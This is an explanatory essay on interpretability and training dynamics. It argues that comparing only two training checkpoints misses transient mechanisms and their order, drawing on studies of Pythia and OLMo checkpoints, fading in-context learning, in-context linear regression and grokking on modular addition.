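# Transient and order-dependent mechanisms that a comparison of two training endpoints misses

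## What a comparison of two training endpoints measures

An endpoint comparison is a way to study what training does to a neural network. A researcher takes two saved copies of one model, one from the start of a stretch of training and one from the end, measures both in the same way, and attributes the difference to the training in between. The researcher can measure the model's answers. In interpretability research, which tries to explain how such networks work inside, researchers more often measure internal parts and call the comparison "model diffing". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, has a section on model diffing and covers "longitudinal analysis", the study of a model at many moments of its training, in a different chapter. The separation is reasonable because the two methods measure different things.

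### Training as a series of small steps

A language model takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The output depends on the model's weights, millions or billions of numbers that start at random values. At each training step, a program runs a batch of text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error.

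Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built to study this process, gives an idea of how long the series is. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that each model trained for 143,000 steps on batches of about 2.1 million tokens, or some 300 billion tokens in total. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights that the developers save after a particular step.

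Developers now train most models in several stages with different data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its Olmo 3 models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. "Midtraining" then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and a third stage used another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers, for instance to maths problems, and training makes the answers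 that pass more likely.

### Heads, circuits and ablation

Pythia and the OLMo models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a simpler processing block called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Pythia's one-billion-parameter model has 16 layers of eight heads. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, dividing a fixed amount of attention among those positions. Some heads do this in ways that people can describe. For example, when token A reappears after an earlier "A B", an induction head puts its attention on B and raises the probability that B comes next. Many other heads put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, a pattern called an attention sink.

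Heads of this kind are easy to score. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) runs a model on 2,000 artificial sequences, each containing a random pair A B surrounded by filler, with a second A later on. A head's score is its attention to the correct position divided by a baseline for the other positions, so a score of 1 means no preference. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit only if it scores above 50.

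A high score describes where a head attends, but the model may not use the head's output. Researchers test this by ablating the head (removing or replacing its output) and checking whether the behaviour suffers. Xu sets the outputs of a whole group of heads to zero and compares the damage with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

A circuit is a larger unit, which Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) define in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* as the smallest subset of a model's components and connections that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. In one task, the model should continue sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, they run the sentence through the model but replace the activity on every connection outside the circuit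 with activity from a corrupted version, in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still outputs "Mary", the circuit suffices. They look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance, and it often contains less than 5% of the connections. The test applies to one checkpoint at a time, and Tigges and colleagues note that most circuit research uses the one from the end of pretraining.

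### The usual pairs

Some endpoint comparisons set a trained model against its own random starting point. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (Ashoff and Rodu, 2026) does this for successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, measuring how far the arrangement of word meanings in each has moved from that of the untrained network. Other comparisons use an early and a late checkpoint from pretraining. Very often the two endpoints are a base model and its instruction-tuned version, partly because many developers publish only those two.

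Two recent studies illustrate the constraint. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. It compares only the base and final versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but can follow the change from stage to stage for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the open model family Apertus. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which studies models' tendency to agree with the user, has only a base and an Instruct version for Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but four checkpoints for OLMo 2 7B.

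The two models' names can also mislead. "Instruct" in the OLMo releases means the model after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, so the difference between base and Instruct is the sum of three differences, and many combinations of the three give the same sum. A base model may also have already been trained on instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining, before post-training began.

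### Net change and total change

The limit of the method is a matter of arithmetic. Take any quantity m that a researcher can measure at every checkpoint, and number the checkpoints from 0 to T. Two endpoints give the net change:

N = m(T) − m(0)

The total change along the way is the sum of all the moves between neighbouring checkpoints, with falls counted as positive:

V = |m(1) − m(0)| + |m(2) − m(1)| + … + |m(T) − m(T−1)|

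V is never smaller than the size of N, and the two are equal only if m never reversed direction. When they differ, the gap consists of equal amounts of increase and decrease in m, which cancel out in N.

The following figures are invented. They give the induction scores of four heads at three checkpoints.

| Invented head | Start | Middle | End | Net change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
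| P | 1 | 150 | 1 | 0 | 298 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 150 | 150 | 149 | 149 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 150 | 149 | 149 |

P and Q have the same endpoint scores, although P became a strong induction head during training and then stopped being one. A researcher can distinguish them by the total change in their scores, adding rises and falls together. Distinguishing R from S, which differ only in when they changed, requires the scores in order, with the point in training at which each was measured.

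Real quantities behave like head P surprisingly often, though rarely so cleanly. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* tracks the overall size of the MLP weights in Pythia models. It climbs quickly, peaks between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declines, though in the largest model studied it mostly levels off. The distance of the MLP weights from their initial values follows much the same curve, so in the smaller models these weights end training closer to their starting point than they were a quarter of the way through. Conjecture suspects the cause is weight decay, a standard setting that constantly pulls weights towards zero, but did not test this.

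*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), a study of how models look up facts stated in the prompt, offers a case more relevant to mechanisms. One of its tests reads OLMo 2 7B only at block 16. The ceiling on the score there was 55.9% after 416 billion tokens, between 24.3% and 35.9% from 839 billion to 3.9 trillion, and 61.8% after midtraining. The net change is 5.9 percentage points, but the total change, counting both the fall and the recovery, is at least 69. The paper links the drop to the relevant processing moving between layers while the test stayed at block 16. A large total change in a measurement is therefore a reason to look closer, but it does not by itself prove that the model lost anything.

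Noise can inflate the sum of the sizes of the changes between checkpoints. If each reading has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, two neighbouring readings will differ by about 1.1s on average even when nothing has happened, which adds up to more than 170s over the 153 intervals between Pythia's checkpoints. Sparse sampling can lower the sum, because leaving out a checkpoint never raises it and a mechanism that appears and disappears between two saved checkpoints adds nothing to it.

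The net change is still a valid measurement. Someone who wants to know whether a finished model contains induction heads only needs to examine that model. But inferring what training did from the difference between two checkpoints can lead to errors.

### What goes missing, and what would recover it

That step loses three kinds of information. One is about transient mechanisms, which have a causal effect at some checkpoint between the endpoints but at neither endpoint. A score like head P's is not enough to establish that a mechanism is transient; ablating it must also hurt performance at an intermediate checkpoint and not at either endpoint. Another is order, as with heads R and S. If two abilities are both absent at the start and present at the end, the endpoints cannot show which appeared first, let alone whether one helped the other to form.

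Finally, comparing two endpoints doesn't show whether training might have reached a different final model from the same data and objective if the data had come in another order or the weights had started at other random values. Researchers call this sensitivity path dependence. They can use a single run's checkpoints to recover the vanished mechanism and the order of events, as far as the checkpoints' spacing allows, but even a complete record of one run covers only the path that run took. Evidence about other paths has to come from more runs or from intervening in the run itself.

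Some small models have been trained more than once. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes nine Pythia training runs beyond the main release, each with a different seed, the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and usually its data order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses six runs of Parc-Pythia, a 160-million-parameter model. When the seed sets both the weights and the data order, a difference between two runs shows that the initial weights, the data order, or both affected the result, but not which.

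An intervention can be more specific. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of Pythia runs after changing most pronouns in the data to feminine ones, which lowered measured gender bias on the benchmark they had targeted. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) restarts OLMo 2 1B at the end of pretraining, step 1,907,359, and repeats midtraining on Ai2's sequence of data with some pieces replaced. Besides the weights, the study loads the saved state of the optimiser, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to size its next step. Both experiments test the influence of the data's content, whereas a test of order would rearrange the same content. An experiment that begins late in training also leaves everything before the restart unchanged.

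### Which checkpoints are public

All of this depends on developers publishing more than a final model. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes "open-weight" releases, which leave out the exact training data and its order, from "open-recipe" releases, which also include the code, intermediate results such as checkpoints, and either the data or a way to rebuild it.

The original Pythia suite, which remains the reference point, has models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained once on the Pile, a text collection, and once on a version of it with near-duplicates removed. Every model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network at step 0, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Within each version of the Pile, all sizes received the same data in the same order, and researchers can look up the exact batch used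 at any step.

Later suites use far more data and better training recipes, but in most of them the checkpoints start later in training. The table gives each suite's earliest public checkpoint after training began.

| Model | Earliest checkpoint, in tokens | Tokens by the end | Share of training already over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 300 billion | 0.0007% |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 3.05 trillion | 0.07% |
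| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 5.1 trillion | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 billion | 3.9 trillion | 0.03% |
| OLMo 3 7B | about 4 billion | 5.9 trillion | 0.07% |
| Apertus 8B | 210 billion | 15 trillion | 1.4% |

The dates for the first three models come from Xu. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) gives the starting point for OLMo 2, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the starting points for OLMo 3 and Apertus. The end points for the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models exclude midtraining.

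The absolute token counts matter more than the percentages. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models. Xu finds them already present at OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, which shows only that they formed at some point before then. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues ran into the same problem with OLMo 3 in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Pythia models begin to learn word forms such as plurals and verb endings within about 100 million tokens, and Pythia has six checkpoints after step 0 in that span. In their list, OLMo 3's first checkpoint after step 0 is step 1,000, at roughly 4 billion tokens. For OLMo 2 1B, Ai2 has filled part of this gap with a separate early-training series, which *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses.

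The OLMo family's advantage is its coverage of the later stages of training. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parallel blocks. It has a long series of pretraining checkpoints starting at step 5,000. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) uses 34 of these, along with five midtraining checkpoints and the Base, SFT, DPO and Instruct models of a later version. OLMo 2 7B also has Base, SFT, DPO and Instruct releases, and its Instruct model has six intermediate checkpoints, one every 60 steps up to step 360.

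OLMo 3 covers the most stages of training. Its 7B base model has separate checkpoint series for pretraining (up to step 1,413,814), midtraining and long-text extension, each with its own step count. Post-training then branches into Think models, which write out their reasoning; Instruct models, which answer directly; and RL-Zero models, which Ai2 trained with reinforcement learning without any SFT beforehand.

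These records have flaws. Ashoff and Rodu explain that Ai2 made the final OLMo 2 1B model by running midtraining three times from the same starting point and averaging the resulting weights, so the last change in that series comes from averaging rather than from a training step. For OLMo 3's RL-Zero series, *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) could establish only that the final release comes from some point after step 1,900. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that 10 of 40 checkpoints in BLOOM, an older multilingual family, were byte-for-byte duplicates, and discarded both members of each pair because nothing showed which step label was right.

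The newest suite, Olmicro, dates from 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents its five base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, as an update of Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. Olmicro has 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across pretraining, midtraining and long-text extension, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Methods that score attention heads will apply only to the 20% of its layers that use full attention, because the rest are recurrent layers, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier positions. Pythia and the OLMo models up to OLMo 3 are still better for studying heads and circuits.

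## Strategies that are learned and later replaced

Training can remove a whole strategy as well as a single head. The clearest cases come from small, purpose-built models. Researchers gave them tasks that can be solved in more than one way and trained them far longer than most studies do. In image labelling and linear regression, the models first learned a method that works on new data, then replaced it with one that relies on the training data. In modular arithmetic, the models instead memorised first and learned the general method later.

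### In-context learning that fades

A model can label an item by in-context learning, which uses the examples in its prompt and changes no weights, or by in-weights learning, which recalls an association stored in the weights during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that allows both. The task is built from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 images of each. The model receives eight labelled images and predicts the label of a ninth, the query. Three of the eight show the same character as the query, so the model can find a match and copy its label. Every character also keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can instead memorise the labels and ignore the examples.

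Accuracy on such sequences cannot show which strategy a model uses, so Singh and colleagues wrote a separate test for each. In the in-context test, the model sees four images of each of two characters. One character is labelled 0 and the other 1, at random for each sequence. Memorised labels don't help, so a model can beat 50% only by using the examples. The in-weights test uses the usual labels, but none of the eight examples shows the query's character, so the model has to remember the right label out of 1,600.

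In the main experiment, with a 12-layer transformer, accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the curve that developers usually watch did not show the decline in in-context accuracy. Most of the runs lasted up to 50 million steps, and the two seeds behaved alike.

Chan and colleagues had already used these settings in a 2022 study and found that the settings strongly encouraged in-context learning. They saw no decay because they stopped training at 500,000 steps, before the peak. They saw in-context learning fade on other data, where some sequences contained no match to copy, but that is less surprising because copying cannot solve those sequences. Singh and colleagues found the decay even when copying would have solved every training sequence.

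The result of an endpoint comparison depends on when the run stops. At 500,000 steps, a comparison with the untrained network suggests that training teaches the model to learn from context. At the end of the long run, the same comparison suggests that training teaches it to store labels. Both are right about the net change, but the second is badly misleading about the course of training because it misses the earlier period when the model learned from context.

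Several changes to the set-up slowed the decay without preventing it. With more characters to learn, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more gently. It also declined more gently in wider models, but depth made no consistent difference. When a few characters were common and many were rare, as with words in natural text, the peak came much later and the decline was shallow, though an extreme skew stopped in-context learning from appearing at all. Replacing the images with word vectors from the LLaMA language models made in-context learning fade sooner.

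L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, did preserve in-context learning. With a moderate penalty, in-context learning lasted until training ended, and in-weights learning became the transient strategy instead. With a penalty above 0.0001, in-context learning decayed again and in-weights learning never developed. Singh and colleagues infer that copying from context needs smaller weights than memorising does. The penalty helped when they applied it to the MLP layers or the image encoder, but not when they applied it to the attention layers alone. Other research locates memorised facts in MLP layers, so this result fits their view that the two strategies compete for capacity in the model and that in-context learning survives when the penalty discourages memorising.

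### The hybrid that takes over

In the 2023 results, the model labelled its training sequences perfectly but improved only very slowly on the in-weights test, which simple memorisation does not easily explain. Singh and colleagues attributed the slow improvement to the test sequences being unlike the training ones. A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), found that in a smaller model the strategy that replaces in-context learning is not pure memorisation.

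This model has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. It learns 12,800 characters (Omniglot plus flipped and rotated copies) and sees only two labelled images before the query, one of which matches it. The researchers added two tests. One shows the correct label attached to the wrong image, with no match for the query. The other includes a match but swaps the two labels, so that copying gives one answer and memory gives the other. Together the four tests separate three strategies:

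| Test | Copying from a match | Memory, limited to the labels shown | Pure memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random new labels, 0 and 1 | succeeds | chance | chance |
| Correct label shown with the wrong image | chance | succeeds | succeeds |
| Correct label not shown | chance | chance | succeeds |
| The two labels swapped | swapped label | trained label | trained label |

The final model fits the middle column. It scores 98.7% when the correct label appears in the context with the wrong image, where chance is 50%, but barely beats chance when the correct label is missing. It uses what it has memorised only to choose between the labels in its context, a strategy Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. This hybrid strategy coexisted with in-context learning from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance moved steadily towards the hybrid.

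Both strategies use second-layer heads to find a label and copy it to the output, but their first-layer heads behave differently. For in-context learning, the model uses an induction circuit. First-layer heads attend to the previous position, which adds information about each image to the label that follows it. Second-layer heads then attend to the label whose image resembles the query. In the hybrid, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead, so the label no longer carries information about the image before it. The second-layer heads then select the label that was paired with the query's character during training.

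Singh and colleagues mixed weights from different checkpoints of one run and showed that the change of strategy happens in the first layer. When they put the final second layer into each earlier checkpoint, the model behaved as it had originally, except during a short period at the start of training. When they instead held the first layer fixed at one checkpoint and took the second layer from later checkpoints, the model's behaviour did not change.

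This sharing explains why the hybrid helps in-context learning to appear. In-context learning had emerged quickly on the ordinary data, where the hybrid also works. When the researchers trained a model on sequences with reshuffled labels, which only in-context learning can solve, it got stuck. It learned quickly once they gave it the finished second layer from the ordinary run. However, that layer had once been part of an in-context circuit, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from a model trained only on data that the hybrid can solve and in-context learning cannot. Layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training still worked, but earlier and later ones did not. A model that is slowly learning the hybrid builds a usable second layer along the way, and in-context learning is the quicker way to complete the circuit.

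The hybrid then displaces in-context learning because the two strategies need the first-layer heads to attend to different places. The hybrid also has a long-run advantage because it matches the query to a label that never varies, whereas in-context learning has to match it to a different drawing of the same character. Once the hybrid has fully formed, in-context learning does not come back. When training continued on ordinary data, late checkpoints from the hybrid-only run never developed in-context learning, though early ones did for a while.

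Singh and colleagues condense this into a toy model with four vectors, a to d, and the loss

(A + μ) × B + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

A is the error of the in-context strategy, which needs a, b and c, and B is the error of the hybrid, which needs d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c represent the second layer. The last term penalises having a and d at the same time. Because d is eight times as long as a, d takes longer to learn. Even a perfect in-context strategy (A = 0) leaves a loss of μB, which only the hybrid can remove. In simulations, the vector a forms first and then shrinks back to zero, but if μ is zero it stays.

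Setting μ to zero amounts to making in-context learning as accurate as the hybrid. To do this with real data, the researchers used exactly the same image for the query and its match. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer model. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model like the one from 2023, but in-context learning fades so slowly in that model on ordinary data that it had not fully disappeared in the comparison run.

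A careful researcher who compared only the initial and final weights could describe the hybrid correctly but would have no reason to suspect that the second-layer heads had ever served another strategy. The researcher would also find it odd that accuracy falls from 98.7% to 57.5% when the first layer stops influencing what those heads match the query against, since a model with a single layer can learn the hybrid. The overlap with the induction circuit may explain this drop. The earlier strategy may also have left a lasting trace, since the final second layer of the ordinary run could still support in-context learning, while second layers from late in the hybrid-only run could not. But the two runs used different data throughout, so the earlier strategy is only one possible cause of this difference.

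### From ridge regression to the training tasks

The same kind of replacement occurs in a problem simple enough that formulas give the best possible answers. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each x is a list of eight random numbers, and y = t·x plus noise, where t, the "task", is a hidden list of eight coefficients. The model predicts each y from its x and the pairs before it. Each sequence has one task, drawn from a fixed pool of M tasks that the researchers sampled from a Gaussian distribution before training.

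Both of the ideal predictors estimate t and then multiply the estimate by x. Ridge regression is the general one:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the x values seen so far, y their outcomes, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. This is ordinary least-squares fitting with a slight pull towards zero. It makes no use of the pool and is the best method for tasks drawn fresh from the Gaussian. The specialised predictor, called dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error), takes a weighted average of the M tasks in the pool:

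t̂ = Σ wₘtₘ / Σ wₘ, with wₘ = exp(−Σ(yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

The method gives more weight to tasks in the pool that fit the examples better. No other method does better on the training data, but this method's estimate can never fall outside the range of the pool.

Ridge regression and the specialised predictor can give very different estimates. Suppose, in one dimension, that the pool contains only t = 1 and t = −1, the true task is t = 3, and the model has been given one example, x = 1 and y = 3. With Carroll and colleagues' noise variance of 0.125, ridge regression estimates t as 3/1.125, or about 2.67. The specialised predictor gives t = 1 and t = −1 relative weights of e⁻¹⁶ and e⁻⁶⁴, so its estimate is almost exactly 1.

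The number of tasks in the pool, or task diversity, determines the path of training. With very few tasks, the model went straight to the specialised predictor. With 16 to 128, its error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of the specialised predictor. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this pattern in 2024. With 182 or 256 tasks, the model ended up between the two, and with 362 or more it reached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended.

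The model trained on 128 tasks came close to learning general regression before it specialised. Someone with only the first and last checkpoints would miss this. They would see a threshold between models that memorise and models that generalise, and would probably conclude that the 128-task model never learned general regression.

### Loss against complexity

Why would a model adopt a less accurate solution first and give it up later? Carroll and colleagues answer with a result from singular learning theory, which applies Bayesian statistics to models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of weights. It spreads probability over all possible sets, and n samples of data shift that probability. The free energy F of a region of weights is the negative logarithm of its share of the probability, up to a constant, so a lower F means a more probable region. Around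 a given solution, to leading order,

F = nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss per sample and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that works like a count of the parameters the solution really uses. If many weights can change without affecting the loss, λ is small.

Let solution 1 be the general one and solution 2 the specialised one, with a lower loss (L2 < L1) and a higher complexity (λ2 > λ1). Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

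F1 − F2 = n(L1 − L2) − (λ2 − λ1) log n

While this is negative, the general solution is more probable. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only with its logarithm, so the accurate solution must win in the end. The switch comes where the two terms are equal:

n / log n = (λ2 − λ1) / (L1 − L2)

If the gap is 20 in λ and 0.001 in loss, the right-hand side is 20,000, which puts the switch at about n = 250,000 (using natural logarithms). At 10,000 samples, F1 − F2 is 10 − 184 = −174, which strongly favours the general solution. At a million samples, it is 1,000 − 276 = 724, which strongly favours the specialised one. Halving the gap in loss moves the switch to about n = 527,000.

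This account fits the effect of task diversity. With very few training tasks, the specialised solution is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so nothing draws the model towards ridge regression. As the number of tasks grows, the specialised solution becomes more complex and its advantage in accuracy shrinks, and both changes delay the switch to it. To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for their trained networks by perturbing the weights slightly and measuring the average rise in loss. For models that ended on the specialised solution, λ increased with the number of tasks and exceeded the value for ridge regression at about the diversity where models began to approach ridge regression before specialising. Above 32 tasks, however, λ unexpectedly stopped increasing, perhaps because those networks only approximate the specialised predictor. The value for ridge regression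 also came from separate models trained on many tasks, not from intermediate checkpoints of the models that later specialised. The estimates support the account of which solution is simpler but cannot predict when the switch will happen.

The sample size n describes a learner that considers every possible set of weights at once, so it does not correspond to a number of training steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains real networks step by step, has one set of weights at a time and can only change it locally, so it may take a long time to reach a better solution elsewhere, or never reach it. The learning rate and batch size also affect how far the model gets in a thousand steps, but neither appears in the formula. According to the formula, ridge regression must always give way eventually, but in experiments with 362 or more tasks it never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest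 that the cause could be limited capacity, too little training, a declining ability to change, or a real difference between the two kinds of learning, but they leave the question open.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use a similar trade-off but express it in training steps. They treat a model's output as a mixture of the general and the memorising predictor, and derive the step N* at which the two have equal weight:

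N* = (ΔK^β / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, and ΔK^β is its extra complexity, which is estimated by compressing the code and data for each predictor with ordinary software. The other three constants are fitted to the outputs of real transformers. The fitted mixture followed the models' behaviour very closely across regression, classification and a task of guessing the contents of urns. The formula also implies that the time to the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and that it can become infinite if the two predictors end up giving nearly the same answers. However, the constants have to be fitted separately for each setting, so using the formula to predict when a new kind of model will switch requires first training several models of that kind.

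### Two solutions or one

In both of these accounts, two solutions compete. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) argues that in linear regression the general solution is instead an unfinished version of the memorising one. The memorising predictor can be written as a sum of polynomial terms of increasing degree, and the sum up to degree three is approximately ridge regression. A learner that learns simple terms before complicated ones will therefore generalise before it memorises.

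They derive this for kernel regression, which has fixed features and cannot form circuits, and find the same rise and fall in networks whose features they hold almost constant. Those networks did best on new tasks after learning the degree-three term, at roughly 100,000 to a million samples, and got worse from about 10 million samples as they learned the higher-degree terms.

Ridge regression depends only on the mean and covariance of the tasks, so the theory predicts that transformers, too, can memorise only by using finer statistics, the ones that make a finite pool of tasks differ from a true Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance but different kurtosis, which reflects how heavy the tails are. With ordinary kurtosis, the model generalised and then memorised. With 30% of that kurtosis, memorisation started later,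 and with none, the model kept generalising to the end of training. Every pool had the same number of tasks, so diversity alone cannot explain the difference. This is good evidence that the theory applies beyond kernels, though only for linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

If they are right, the general solution in this task is not a transient mechanism in the sense defined earlier, because the low-degree terms still contribute to the final model's answers and later terms have only changed the total. A behaviour can then vanish even though nothing inside the model has stopped working. In the image-labelling case, by contrast, Singh and colleagues traced the change to first-layer heads that stopped attending to the previous position. Those heads lost their earlier function but continue to perform others.

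### Grokking and the memorising circuit

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-understood example, a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and was tested on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%.

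Nanda and colleagues found that the final network turns the numbers a and b into angles wa and wb, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and combines their sines and cosines to get the angle of the sum. For each possible answer c, it then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. With only one value of w, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one, so the network adds the cosines for five "key frequencies", which reinforce one another only at the correct answer. Removing any of the five seriously harms the network's performance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improves it.

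"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" then measures the trained network's key frequencies at earlier points in training. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies from the output, and it shows how well the network can do by memorising. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies and shows how far the general circuit has developed.

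| Epochs | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | falls | high | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | rises | begins to fall | flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

At the end of the first phase, the network could answer the training pairs without the key frequencies it later depended on, so it was using some other mechanism. Nanda and colleagues did not map this memorising circuit part by part, and they know it only as whatever remains when the key frequencies are removed.

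Comparing the random initial weights with the final ones would reveal only the general circuit. This would correctly explain how the finished network adds, but it would not show that the network had once relied on memorisation. Comparing only the network's behaviour at epochs 1,400 and 9,400 would be even more misleading, because training and test loss barely changed between them while the network changed the method it used on the training pairs.

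Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This works only for circuits that survive, because a vanished circuit leaves nothing in the final model from which to derive a measure. To find a vanished circuit, researchers have to recognise it at an intermediate checkpoint or, as here, infer it from what the surviving circuit cannot account for.

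The order of events is better established than their cause. Nanda and colleagues attribute both the formation of the general circuit and the cleanup to weight decay. Weight decay constantly shrinks the weights, which favours the general circuit because it can perform the task with smaller ones. Their networks did not grok without some form of regularisation. Barez and colleagues describe further support from Varma and colleagues, who used the idea to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested different learning rules and found that those that failed to grok left weight in directions that do not affect the training answers. The amount of this weight separated success from failure in all nine configurations.

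However, *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew throughout training. Grokking therefore doesn't always require weight decay, though weight decay may still have done the cleanup in Nanda and colleagues' network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) used weight decay and also found memorisation first, followed by two stages of generalisation, with weight decay dominant in the last.

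The free-energy formula also doesn't explain grokking. The memorizing and general solutions both fit the training data, so their losses are about equal, and the general one is simpler. A Bayesian learner would favour the general solution from the beginning and never need to switch. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off doesn't cover this case, and suggest that terms the formula leaves out might explain it.

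### How far this applies to large language models

None of these experiments used a large language model, and large language models are trained under conditions that should make wholesale replacement less likely. The most important difference is how often the same items repeat. By the time the hybrid had taken over in the two-layer model, at about 20 million sequences, each of the 12,800 characters had been the query some 1,600 times. Common words recur far more often than that in pretraining, but many facts, names and combinations of words appear only a few times, so memorising them is slow. The switch cannot happen if nothing repeats. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a study of in-context classification, gave every context in its main experiments its own set of class definitions, more than 400 million in all. These were too many to memorise, so testing for transience required a separate set-up.

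The 2023 paper by Singh and colleagues lists other factors that protect in-context learning. Text has a huge number of distinct items, most of them rare, and developers usually train language models with weight decay. It warns that when developers train a small model on far more data than usual to make it cheaper to run, the model could gradually lose in-context learning without anyone noticing, while the training loss still improves.

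So far the released checkpoints give little sign of a general decline in models' in-context ability. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), a study of how in-context learning develops, OLMo 2 7B ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts at the end of pretraining and on 69% in the released base model. Most of the gain came within the first 5 billion tokens of midtraining. The training data changed at the same point, so the extra training may not be the reason for the gain.

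A narrower ability does seem to fade in real language models. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) examined checkpoints of MultiBERTs, a set of language models trained with different random seeds. They took sentences like "The dog is happy" and replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors the model had never seen, so that only position in the sentence showed which was the noun. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary text, and applied it to the random vectors. Its accuracy rose sharply early in training but fell back to chance by the end. They saw the same pattern in Pythia 1.4B. If the untrained network is also at chance, as one would expect, a comparison of the two endpoints would miss that the model ever had this ability.

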